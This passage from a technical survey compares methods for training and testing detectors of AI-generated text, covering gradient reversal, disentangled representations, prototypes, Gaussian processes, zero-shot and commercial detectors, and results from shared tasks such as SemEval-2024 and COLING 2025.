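$$\ell_{\text{det}}(\theta) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{src}}(\theta).$$

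With a positive $\beta$, the encoder learns features that improve the source head's predictions, which is multi-task training. With a negative $\beta$, it learns to make those predictions worse by removing whatever reveals the source. Developers implement the negative case with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the source head. The layer passes the text's vector through unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation.

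Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *EAGLE*, applied gradient reversal to generators. They trained RoBERTa on news by five of the older models in TuringBench and tested it on a sixth. They also added a contrastive loss, which makes a copy of each text with some words replaced by synonyms and pulls the vectors of the two versions together. If $z$ and $\tilde z$ are those vectors, $\text{sim}$ is their similarity and $t$ is a constant, the loss is

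$$\ell_{\text{ctr}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z,\tilde z)/t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\text{sim}(z,z_j)/t)},$$

where the sum covers every other vector in the batch. It is low when a text is closer to its own altered copy than to anything else.

The full method had a higher AUROC than plain pooling on five of the six generators, with an average of 0.949 against 0.905. On GPT-2 XL it was worse, at 0.940 against 0.995. The results for gradient reversal are less favorable in the ablation, which removes one component at a time.

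| Training | CTRL | GROVER | XLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 0.902 | 0.895 | 0.970 |
| Gradient reversal only | 0.763 | 0.883 | 0.932 |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.948 | 0.814 | 0.968 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.980 |

Gradient reversal alone did worse than plain pooling on all three generators, and helped only when combined with the contrastive loss. The table also casts doubt on the gain reported for XLM in the main comparison. Plain pooling scores 0.970 on XLM in this table but 0.864 in the main comparison, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the two detectors as essentially similar. Using the higher score reduces the gain from 0.116 to 0.010.

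They then tested the same kind of detector on text from Claude, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average over the six ways to choose five training generators, the full method detected 58% of GPT-4 text and plain pooling detected 33%. The full method's recall had a standard deviation of 37 points across those choices, so the choice of training generators mattered at least as much as the method. They give no false positive rate for this test, so the detector may simply have flagged more text overall, including human writing.

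*LLM-DetectAIve* (Abassy, Elozeiri and colleagues, 2024) also tested gradient reversal, using six domains. It extended M4GT-Bench with humanised and polished texts and trained detectors to distinguish four degrees of machine involvement. Gradient reversal raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.6% to 95.2%, but switching to DeBERTa without gradient reversal raised it to 95.7%. These tests all used familiar domains, where gradient reversal should matter least. On two unseen collections, the detector's accuracy fell to 66.9% and 60.1%, but the paper doesn't compare results with and without reversal there.

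Gradient reversal also needs balanced data more than ordinary training does. If 78% of one source's texts are human-written and 44% of another's are, the source helps predict whether a text is human or AI, so an encoder that removes information about the source also has to remove some information about the class.

### How opposite ideas can both help

A cue can depend on the domain, like length in HC3, or hold everywhere. Multi-task training makes the first kind usable and gradient reversal favours the second, so a detector could benefit from both if it kept them apart. *What's in a Domain?* (2018), on text classification in general, proposes a network that does this. It gives each text two representations. The private one has to predict the domain, the shared one has to hide it, and the final classifier reads both. With $\ell_{\text{src}}^{p}$ and $\ell_{\text{src}}^{s}$ for the losses of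 domain heads on the private and shared representations, the encoders minimise

$$\ell_{\text{det}} + \lambda_g\,\ell_{\text{src}}^{p} - \lambda_d\,\ell_{\text{src}}^{s}.$$

*DEER* (2025) builds an AI-text detector on the same division, with some modules that each specialise in one domain and others that learn what the domains share. A router picks the modules for each new text, so the user doesn't have to name the domain. The router is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct detection. *DEER* reports average accuracy 2.3 points higher than earlier detectors on unseen datasets and 1.4 points higher on familiar ones, which are modest gains given how much more complicated the detector is.

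### Separating authorship from generator

Pu and colleagues published the most detailed recent method of this type in April 2026. It starts from a BERT encoder and splits the text's vector into two branches. Branch $a$ should contain only what separates human from machine text, and branch $g$ only what identifies the generator. Training therefore needs a generator label for each machine text as well as the usual human-or-machine label.

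The first step limits how much each branch can store, following a principle called the information bottleneck. A representation $z$ should keep information about the label $y$ and discard other information about the text $x$:

$$\min\;\big[-I(z;y) + \beta\, I(x;z)\big],$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so the method replaces the first with the ordinary classification loss. For the second, each branch produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every coordinate, and training draws random values from those distributions. A penalty then measures how far the distributions are from a reference that doesn't depend on the text. For a standard normal reference, where the method starts, the penalty is

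$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

Detail that doesn't help classification is penalized and tends to get lost in the random noise. The penalty has very little weight, though. Pu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.000005, so a penalty of 1,000 adds only 0.005 to the loss, while a pure guess between human and machine adds 0.69. The random noise may therefore remove more of the unhelpful detail than the penalty does.

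The second step deliberately contaminates each branch with the other. For text $i$, the method takes the detection vector $a_j$ of another text in the batch and rescales it to the mean and spread of $g_i$, the generator vector of text $i$. It then mixes the result, $\phi(g_i,a_j)$, into $a_i$:

$$\tilde a_i = \gamma\, a_i + (1-\gamma)\,\phi(g_i, a_j), \qquad \gamma \text{ random between } 0.5 \text{ and } 1.$$

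The detection head must still predict the label of text $i$, so it can't depend on fine details that such mixing destroys. Branch $g$ gets the same treatment. Each machine text gets an additional contaminated copy because the detector misclassifies machine texts more often. The extra copies also give the machine class more weight in the loss, which could shift the balance between missed machine text and false alarms.

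The third step uses gradient reversal. With both heads frozen, training updates the encoders so that the detection head can predict correctly from $a$ but the generator head can't, and the reverse for $g$.

Pu and colleagues tested the method by leaving one of seven MAGE families out of training at a time. The table shows percent accuracy on the omitted family for their method, plain BERT, PECOLA (a detector that combines selective text alterations with contrastive training) and two methods based on token probabilities.

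| Missing family | Their method | BERT | PECOLA | GLTR | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 56.9 | 57.3 |
| OpenAI GPT | 82.7 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| LLaMA | 88.0 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| OPT | 89.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| GLM | 94.1 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 69.9 |
| BLOOM | 96.7 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| EleutherAI | 97.2 | 96.7 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
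| Average | 88.1 | 84.3 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 71.6 |

The largest gain highlighted in the paper, 24.2 points, is over Fast-DetectGPT on GLM. Over plain BERT, the gain averages 3.8 points, ranging from 0.3 on BLOOM to 8.0 on FLAN-T5, and is largest on the model families where BERT scores lowest. PECOLA and the two other trained methods in the comparison, SCRN and IT:CLUST, all had lower average scores than plain BERT, so a method that performs best in its own paper can still do worse than ordinary fine-tuning when another paper tests it.

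The ablation adds one component at a time.

| Detector | FLAN-T5 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.9 | 82.1 |
| + two branches | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| + information bottleneck | 65.2 | 87.1 |
| + contamination between branches | 66.8 | 88.3 |
| + adversarial adaptation | 68.9 | 89.1 |

The bottleneck contributes the most, and splitting the vector does little by itself. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the overall gain on these two families is more trustworthy than the ranking of the steps. Simpler noise may achieve some of the same effect. *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) uses perturbations that change during training and reports an average accuracy of 86.1% on seven unseen combinations of corpus and generator, at least 5.6 points above its baselines. Most of its errors were false positives.

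More training data helped BERT about as much as the new method did. Pu and colleagues first tested on a version of MAGE trimmed to 20 generators. When they repeated the test on the full corpus, plain BERT averaged 88.2% and their method averaged 91.8%. The comparison is rough because the test sets changed too, but it suggests that the gains from more data and from the new method add up.

Neither solved the problem of detecting text from recent generators. Trained on MAGE and tested on balanced or nearly balanced sets of about 1,600 texts, the method scored 68.7% on GPT-5, 57.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71.0% on DeepSeek-R1, while BERT scored 61.0%, 51.6% and 63.3%. The gain of 5 to 8 points is useful, but training on text from models of the same period would probably help much more.

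### Several prototypes for each class

Prototype methods change how the detector turns a text's vector into a score. An ordinary detection head draws one flat boundary through the space of vectors, although human text includes film reviews and physics abstracts that have little in common. In MD-ProTector, the August 2026 method of Han and colleagues, each class has eight reference vectors, called prototypes. If $z$ is the text's vector, scaled to length 1, and $p^M_r$ and $p^H_r$ are the machine and human prototypes, the score is

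$$f(x) = \max_r z\cdot p^M_r - \max_r z\cdot p^H_r.$$

A text therefore counts as human if it resembles any one kind of human writing closely enough. Three loss terms determine the positions of the prototypes. The first keeps each prototype near the average of its class, and the second pulls texts toward the prototypes of their own class. The third subtracts the class average from every vector and points each prototype toward the remainder for its own group of texts, so that the eight prototypes don't all end up in the same place. The method doesn't require domain or generator labels.

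Their experiments are the best available comparison of training methods because all five methods use the same encoder, data and rule for choosing the threshold. SupCon places texts of the same class close together. DeTeCtive also groups them by author and style, and labels a new text by its nearest neighbours in the training data. DSVDD packs machine texts into a compact region and treats anything outside it as human. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then machine recall at a 5% false positive rate, as percentages.

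| Method | MAGE, known sources | MAGE, new generators | MAGE, new domains | M4, new languages | RAID, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 90.8 / 95.2 | 89.8 / 87.6 | 68.0 / 43.8 | 76.7 / 81.4 | 86.8 / 6.1 |
| SupCon | 94.8 / 68.7 | 90.9 / 67.4 | 75.1 / 15.8 | 83.8 / 27.3 | 77.7 / 11.7 |
| DeTeCtive | 94.8 / 76.9 | 91.7 / 72.9 | 76.7 / 17.8 | 92.7 / 40.4 | 87.7 / 32.3 |
| DSVDD | 94.4 / 93.9 | 90.7 / 86.7 | 79.1 / 66.8 | 81.1 / 87.5 | 86.2 / 3.5 |
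| MD-ProTector | 95.1 / 95.1 | 91.3 / 88.6 | 78.6 / 40.6 | 86.0 / 43.0 | 88.2 / 72.2 |

The plain classifier has the lowest balanced accuracy of the five methods on every test except RAID, where it ranks third. At a fixed false positive rate, it is within a point of the best method on known sources and new generators, and second only to DSVDD on new domains and languages. It has the highest AUROC of the five on new generators (0.970) and on M4 (0.958). The newer methods' advantage on those tests therefore comes mostly from better threshold placement. This helps people who have no human texts from the new source, since those who do can set the plain classifier's threshold directly.

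The choice of threshold doesn't fully explain two of the gains. MD-ProTector detects 72% of RAID's machine texts, compared with 6% for the plain classifier. DSVDD detects 67% of machine texts in new MAGE domains, compared with 44%. DSVDD suits that test because it doesn't have to learn what every kind of human writing looks like. However, it still flagged 37% of human texts at the threshold chosen on familiar domains, so it needs local calibration as much as the other methods do.

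DSVDD's advantage disappears on RAID, where it catches under 4% of machine texts at the strict threshold. RAID's extreme shortage of human training texts may be part of the reason, and might also hold back the plain classifier. Batches in these experiments kept each dataset's ratio of human to machine texts, so on RAID about 7 of every 256 texts were human. The comparison does not include a plain classifier trained with balanced sampling.

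Generator labels didn't help on this problem. Han and colleagues rebuilt SAMP, a prototype method that groups machine texts by generator. It scored 93.4% on MAGE's known sources, while their own method scored 95.0% from the same starting point.

### Detectors built from a few local texts

*Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (Khan and Andrews, 2026) assumes instead that the user can supply 32 human and 32 machine texts from the domain where the detector will work. The machine texts can come from any available generator.

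Their detector examines each text in three ways, or "views". The first measures how close its style is to the average human and machine text in the small training set. The second uses two zero-shot scores, from Fast-DetectGPT and the average rank of the words. The third uses eight simple counts, such as the number of sentences. A separate Gaussian process handles each view. This is a classifier that estimates a value $\mu$ for each new text together with a variance $v$, which grows as the text becomes less like the training examples. The probability of machine authorship is

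$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu = 2$, the probability is 98% if the variance is zero and 74% if it is 9, so unfamiliar texts get less confident scores. Half of the 64 texts train the Gaussian processes, and the other half train a logistic regression that combines the three probabilities.

The test texts had been edited, paraphrased or otherwise altered in ways absent from training. The table gives AUROC restricted to false positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

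| Detector | RAID news | RAID Reddit | DetectRL, paraphrased | PAN 2025, machine-continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian processes | 0.930 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.612 |
| RoBERTa trained on the same 64 texts | 0.925 | 0.711 | 0.635 | 0.539 |
| Public MAGE detector | 0.529 | 0.582 | 0.699 | 0.502 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.741 | 0.649 | 0.627 | 0.684 |
| Binoculars | 0.683 | 0.572 | 0.695 | 0.657 |

On RAID news, the difference between the Gaussian processes and RoBERTa is tiny compared with the standard deviations of their results, 0.10 and 0.16 respectively. Training on local texts clearly mattered more there than the type of classifier. A RoBERTa trained on 64 news texts far outperformed a public detector trained on hundreds of thousands of texts from ten datasets. On DetectRL's paraphrased texts, the public detector outperforms the locally trained RoBERTa, and the new method has a real lead.

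Within the method, combining views raised the score on RAID from 0.773 for the best single view to 0.884 for all three. Kristanto and colleagues combined similar components more simply, using a weighted average with about 55% of the weight on RoBERTa, 30% on a DetectGPT-style score and 15% on a classifier that used writing statistics. They report 94.2% accuracy, but only on their own corpus.

The evidence that the Gaussian processes give trustworthy probabilities is mixed. On RAID news, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged 0.24, compared with 0.11 for Fast-DetectGPT. But their variance can help identify unsuitable input. When Khan and Andrews trained the style view on English news and applied it to Arabic news from M4, the variance rose sharply, so the detector could abstain on such texts. They didn't measure detection accuracy on M4.

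### Zero-shot detectors under the same tests

A zero-shot detector can do worse than a trained one on new sources, even though it has no training sources to overfit. In the leave-one-family-out test on MAGE by Pu and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 12.7 points less than plain BERT and was behind on every family. Some of the zero-shot figures in that comparison need caution. Fast-DetectGPT is listed with an accuracy of 57.3% and an F1 of 74.9% on FLAN-T5, but no test set could give an F1 above 73% with that accuracy. The two numbers probably come from different thresholds or different texts.

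The older TuringBench test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is consistent with the MAGE result. DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.61 across the six generators, while a RoBERTa tested on each generator after training on the other five averaged 0.90.

Zero-shot detectors do better than trained ones on new domains. *WaveDetect* (2026) found that RoBERTa and RADAR fell to an average AUROC of about 0.42 on unfamiliar subjects, worse than guessing, while Binoculars held up fairly well except on legal text. *WaveDetect*'s method, which analyses how token probabilities rise and fall through a text, averaged 0.956. The paper attributes RoBERTa's failure to overfitting on the vocabulary of the training domain. Broad training appears to prevent such a severe failure, since the plain classifier trained on nine MAGE domains had an AUROC of 0.893 on the tenth.

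Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also lead the PAN 2025 column in the last table, which covers texts that a person began and a machine continued, so they are useful as a second check on unfamiliar material. However, they take more computing time because they have to run a language model with billions of parameters on every text. Khan and Andrews used one with 7 billion, while the encoder in the MD-ProTector comparison has 125 million.

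### Method, encoder or tuning

In the COLING competition, the official RoBERTa baseline reached a macro-F1 of 73.4%. Gritsai and colleagues got 78.5% from DeBERTa before adding any domain heads, a larger gain than the heads then provided. Their training schedule also differed from the baseline's, so the change of encoder may not explain the whole improvement. The third-placed team reached 82.8% with RoBERTa-base by combining a small add-on module trained for detection with another trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

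As Wang and colleagues note, only 0.27 points separated the top three teams. One team used domain heads, another balanced the classes, and the third added an extra language task, each with a different encoder. Such close scores are much easier to explain if the baseline was poorly tuned and each team fixed it in its own way than if any one of these methods is the key to generalisation.

Han and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate. With MD-ProTector on MAGE's known sources, seven encoders of similar size gave balanced accuracies from 92.9% to 95.1%. Two versions of the same RoBERTa model, with different pretraining, differed by 0.5 points. Removing the loss term that spreads out the prototypes lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 0.3 points over three training runs (range 0.04 to 0.58). Changing how the finished prototypes are combined can have a larger effect. On M4, replacing the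 maximum in the score with a weighted average raised balanced accuracy from 86.0% to 88.5% without retraining.

No method leads on every corpus. DeTeCtive has the best balanced accuracy on M4, DSVDD on new MAGE domains and MD-ProTector on RAID. At a strict threshold, DSVDD is the best of the five on M4 and the worst on RAID. The disentanglement method has the clearest gains over a plain encoder on unseen generators, but all the evidence for them comes from detectors trained on MAGE. Its average gain of 3.8 points is also smaller than the gain Marchitan's team got from balancing classes.

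A developer should therefore start with the changes that take the least work: balancing the classes within each source, comparing two or three encoders, and setting the threshold on human texts from the setting where the detector will be used. The developer should then repeat the training with a few random seeds to learn how much the results vary by chance. If the detector still fails on new domains, DSVDD is worth trying first. If it fails on a new family of generators, the disentanglement method is an option, though adding text from that family is simpler if it is available.

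## Testing on new sources and keeping the detector current

Whichever training method a developer chooses, the detector's score depends heavily on where the test texts come from. The simplest test holds back a random tenth or fifth of the corpus, so it draws on the same sources as training, in the same proportions. If $\epsilon_s$ is the detector's error rate on source $s$ and $w_s$ is that source's share of the corpus, a random split estimates

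$$\sum_s w_s\,\epsilon_s.$$

A source with no texts in the corpus has zero weight here too, so even a perfect score gives no information about it.

In a typical example, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *MGTEVAL*) combined 1,000 human texts with 1,000 texts from one small Qwen model, trained detectors on 80% of them and tested on 200. Their Longformer detector labelled 199 of the 200 correctly. The public HC3 detector, which seems to have had no training on this corpus, got 112 right. They also report 99% machine recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the test had only about 100 human texts, so this can only mean that none of them was flagged as machine-written.

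A larger random split doesn't solve the problem. For a competition at the 2025 COLING conference, Wang and colleagues held back 261,758 English texts. Their RoBERTa baseline scored 96.2% on them, with a sampling error of about 0.04 percentage points, but 74.9% on the final test.

Partial overlap between training and test sources is easier to miss. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used detectors to estimate how much of the web is AI-written. One detector, an open version of the commercial detector Pangram, had been trained on part of a corpus called EditLens. Its recall on fully machine-written English text was 89.9% when the evaluation included other EditLens texts and 72.5% when it didn't.

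### SemEval-2024 Task 8

*SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier competition, built on M4, that tested detectors on new sources. About 125 teams entered its main English track. They trained on M4's five English domains, with text from four generators, and could tune their detectors on a development set that added an unseen generator, BLOOMz, in the same domains. The final test used student essays, a domain absent from both sets, with 16,272 written by humans and 18,000 by six generators, including GPT-4, which was also new.

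The winner's accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 88.5% for a RoBERTa baseline. Fifteen teams beat the baseline. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision, recall and class sizes.

| Detector | Accuracy | Machine recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 96.9% | 98.0% | 4% |
| RoBERTa baseline | 88.5% | 84.0% | 7% |
| 16th place | 88.2% | 99.98% | 25% |
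| 62nd place | 75.4% | 99.4% | 51% |

The baseline and the 16th-placed detector are almost equally accurate, but the baseline wrongly flags far fewer human essays. A detector from the middle of the ranking flagged half of all human essays as AI-generated. New generators can't cause false positives, so the new domain must have caused most of these errors.

The winning team passed token probabilities from four Llama 2 models to a small trained classifier. The runner-up reached 96.1% with RoBERTa, using gradient reversal to remove information about the domain from the model's features. These results show that a detector trained on 2023 text could handle a new domain and a new generator at the same time, though most entries failed to do so. The newest generator in the test was GPT-4, so the results provide little evidence about detection of text from current models.

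### COLING 2025 Task 1

The COLING competition used a much broader training set. Wang and colleagues merged HC3, M4GT-Bench and MAGE, removed repeated texts and split the rest at random, which left 610,767 English texts for training. Teams could use no other data. A second set of 32,557 texts combined human texts from RAID with machine texts from LLM-DetectAIve, and the baseline scored 83.1% on it. The winner, a multi-task system by Gritsai and colleagues, reached a macro-F1 of 83.1% on the final test of 73,941 texts, compared with 73.4% for the baseline.

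The next table gives accuracy in percent for each part of the final test. The paper's text lists some of the winner's scores one column off, so these figures come from its results table. Their averages, weighted by the size of each part, match the overall scores. The third column also gives the accuracy of a detector that always answers "machine".

| Part of the test | Texts | Machine share | Baseline | 1st place | 2nd place | 35th place |
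|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 22,777 | 54.3 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 57.8 |
| IELTS essays | 24,700 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 89.9 | 82.6 | 54.0 |
| CUDRT (including news and theses) | 22,978 | 46.5 | 72.1 | 67.1 | 75.9 | 56.4 |
| MixSet (including email, blogs and speeches) | 3,486 | 82.8 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 66.7 | 82.3 |
| All | 73,941 | 53.1 | 74.9 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 57.2 |

The winner labelled about 6,000 more texts correctly than the baseline. It labelled about 6,500 more essays correctly but did worse than the baseline on both CUDRT and MixSet, so a test with fewer essays could easily have produced a different winner.

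The peer reviews were the easiest part of the test and the least new. The training data already contained peer reviews and 10,374 texts from GPT-4o, which wrote many of the machine reviews in the test. A fair test of unseen sources would count the peer reviews separately.

The ranking is almost reversed on MixSet, where the last-placed team scored far higher than the winner. Of MixSet's 3,486 texts, 2,886 count as machine-generated, so a detector that always answers "machine" would score 82.8%. The last-placed team scored 82.3% on MixSet and 54.0% on the essays, where always answering "machine" would also score 54.0%. Its high MixSet score is therefore not evidence that it can tell machine text from human text.

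The winner's 48.0% is a real failure, though. It recognised between 37% and 58% of the machine texts, depending on how many of the 600 human texts it got right. Wang and colleagues point to the unfamiliar genres and to machine texts altered to look more human. Balanced accuracy would have made the ranking on this part much easier to interpret.

### Essays by second-language writers

The baseline scored only 63.4% on the essays, which come from IELTS, an English test for non-native speakers. The training data also contained student essays, but by native speakers, and Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this difference caused the drop. They report only accuracy, so the baseline could have caught every machine essay while flagging 79% of the human ones, or flagged no human essays while catching 32% of the machine ones.

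Other scores suggest that false positives were the main problem. Eight teams scored above 70% on MixSet, where flagging nearly everything produces a high score, and all of them scored between 54% and 65% on the essays. The winner, which had raised its threshold, scored far higher on the essays and lower on MixSet.

The false positives may come from an imbalance in the training data, which included 40,973 machine-written student essays and only 2,162 human ones, so 95% of the essays were machine-generated. A detector that learned this ratio would, without other evidence, give any essay a score of about 0.95, whoever wrote it. False positives would also be expected if the detectors mistook second-language English for machine text, as commercial detectors did in Liang's 2023 study.

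Class imbalance can't be the whole explanation either. The peer reviews in training were 83% machine-written, and the baseline still scored 92% on new reviews. The human and machine essays may have been harder to tell apart, which would have given the class ratio more influence on the baseline's predictions.

To separate these causes, a developer could collect answers to the same IELTS questions from native speakers and compare the two groups' false positive rates at a fixed threshold. If both rates were high, training on more human essays of any kind should help. If only the second-language writers' rate was high, the developer would need essays by such writers. The winner's accuracy means that it flagged at most 22% of the IELTS writers' essays, so it recognised most of them as human, but even an 11% false positive rate would be far too high for use in a school.

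### A language with no human texts

The imbalance is even clearer in the multilingual part of the same competition, which tested detectors on 15 languages. The best macro-F1 was 79.2%, against 74.2% for the XLM-R baseline. On Italian, the baseline and 20 of the 25 ranked teams scored 52.8% or 52.9%. These nearly identical scores suggest that nearly all the detectors gave every Italian text the same label.

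The training data had 4,174 machine texts in Italian and no human ones, so a detector could lower its loss by treating Italian as a sign of machine authorship. The numbers fit this explanation. The test began with 2,800 Italian texts of each class, and filtering removed 304, leaving 5,296. If all 304 were human, a detector that always answered "machine" would be right 52.9% of the time.

The baseline averaged 81% on the six languages that Wang and colleagues list as unseen in training and 69% on the seven test languages that were in the training set. Wang and colleagues, who count Italian as seen, conclude that accuracy falls significantly on unseen languages, but these results don't support that. Nor do the results show that unseen languages are easier, because genres and class shares differ between the languages. The comparison shows that a developer should count a language or domain as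 covered only if the training data contain both classes.

### COLING 2025 Task 3: no new sources

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), another competition at the same conference, deliberately left out new sources. It tested whether one detector could handle a large but fixed set of generators and domains. The training and test data both came from RAID and covered the same 11 generators and 8 domains, but the test articles were new.

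The two best teams caught 99.4% and 99.3% of unaltered machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%. With RAID's altered texts included, the best score was 97.7%. The top entry on unaltered text was a compressed version of RoBERTa trained with more weight on the human texts, so this result didn't require an especially powerful detector.

These scores can't be compared directly with the 83.1% in Task 1, which scored the labels that teams submitted. As on the RAID leaderboard, each domain had its own threshold, here based on the 200 human texts per domain in the test set itself. Recall of 99.4% at a 5% false positive rate corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 97.2%, which is still far above 83.1%, but the thresholds account for some unknown part of the gap.

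Training on RAID made a large difference in Task 3, where all entries were scored the same way. One team submitted detectors trained entirely on other data, and the better one caught 57.1% of machine texts. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, caught 79.0%.

Mady and colleagues ran the opposite test in October 2026. They took every detector on the RAID leaderboard with public weights and ran each on HC3 Plus and MAGE with one fixed threshold. A detector called ADAL caught 96.3% of RAID's machine texts, but its balanced accuracy was 61% on MAGE and 45% on one part of HC3 Plus. MELD, the best of them on RAID with 99.8%, scored 96% on MAGE but only 67% on that part of HC3 Plus. Wrong thresholds may cause some of these failures too.

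Formatting differences, such as the numbered steps in machine-written recipes, could also have inflated the RAID scores. When Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious differences, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.7 to 89.7.

Dugan and colleagues argue that a fixed set of models is realistic because most machine text in essays, news and papers comes from a few popular models. That is a good reason to train on those models, but which models are popular changes. The examples they gave in January 2025 (Gemini Pro, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o) all have successors now. They also warn that good results on a fixed set don't imply good results on unseen models.

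### Commercial detectors and current models

The most current large test, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general-purpose models given only a text and an instruction to judge who wrote it. On 36,427 texts from 24 datasets, Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 trusted English human texts, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. One of the researchers works at Pangram's developer, which also gave the project free credits.

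Prompted language models have become much better at detecting AI text in a short time. In March 2026, Baidya and colleagues reported that prompted models lagged far behind trained encoders, but the strongest commercial model they tried was GPT-4o-mini, which had an AUROC of 0.909 on ELI5 answers. Desai and colleagues tested each of 72 models on the same 860 texts. Accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight model reached 83%.

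Many of the 24 datasets were public before these models finished training, so Desai and colleagues also tested the detectors on newer texts. On 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released, the prompted models agreed with Pangram on 93 to 98% of them. The news result is weaker evidence because nobody knows who wrote the articles, and two detectors can agree on a wrong answer.

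Prompted models also use shortcuts. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it predated language models. When the model used this argument on machine prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. But replacing every year in 190 dated texts with 2026 changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt twice, so the date was rarely decisive.

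A strong prompted model is now a useful baseline for developers. It needs no labelled corpus, and prompting GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 texts at list prices, compared with $376 for Pangram. A trained encoder can still be worthwhile for people who need to keep texts on their own computers or check millions of them.

A detector can have a higher false positive rate on new sources than on benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of the open Pangram detector to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-generated. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false positives clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have caused many of them.

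The commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 such pages. The open detector flagged 1,593 pages in that sample, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. Pangram 4 also caught 71% of non-English machine text, compared with 36% for the open detector. Although the same company makes both detectors, a test of the open version can be a poor guide to how the paid one performs.

### Text written by people and models together

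All the tests so far need a yes-or-no label, which many real texts don't have. A person may draft an essay and ask a model to polish it, or take a model's outline and write every sentence. Desai and colleagues therefore asked separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. The table shows accuracy, in percent, at identifying who wrote the prose in the 860 texts. ProseLens is a trained research detector.

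| Detector | Human ideas, human prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas, AI prose | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6 | 56.0 | 89.5 | 53.4 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 96.5 | not scored |
| ProseLens | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 48.2 |

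Nearly every detector scores lowest in the last column, partly because of how the texts are labeled. That column counts human text as AI prose if a model edited it at all. In the most lightly edited version of one dataset, the model changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on these texts.

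Visokay and colleagues report results on a less ambiguous collection of 258 English essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote with current models. The models produced a median of 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34.1%, although the two had almost the same recall on RAID's fully machine-written texts (72.0% and 72.7%). Results on fully generated text evidently don't predict results on joint writing. Part of the difference arises because open Pangram has a separate class for AI-edited text, which Visokay and colleagues count as a flag.

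A "mixed" class lets a detector catch partial AI use, but it can also lead to more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT was released. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's rate rose by an order of magnitude when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results also counted, and Pangram's was much higher with "mixed" labels included. A school that only wants to find fully generated essays should therefore ignore the "mixed" label.

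Before collecting texts written partly by a person and partly by a model, a developer should decide what counts as machine-generated. The developer should also record how much of each text the model wrote, and can then report the share of texts the detector flags at, for example, 10%, 50% and 90% machine writing. A single accuracy figure would depend mostly on the developer's definition of machine-generated.

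### Updating the detector

A detector's recall can fall without any change to the detector, because companies revise and replace their models. The developer can check for this by sending the same prompts to the same product every few months and running the detector on the new text. In M4, Wang and colleagues made a comparison over time using ChatGPT text from March and September 2023. Checking only one product can miss much lower recall on another. GPTZero's results in M4 varied widely across generators, and it missed almost all BLOOMz text.

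With 200 new AI texts and a true recall of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a monthly check of this size will reveal a serious drop in recall. The same human texts can be reused until the detector or threshold changes.

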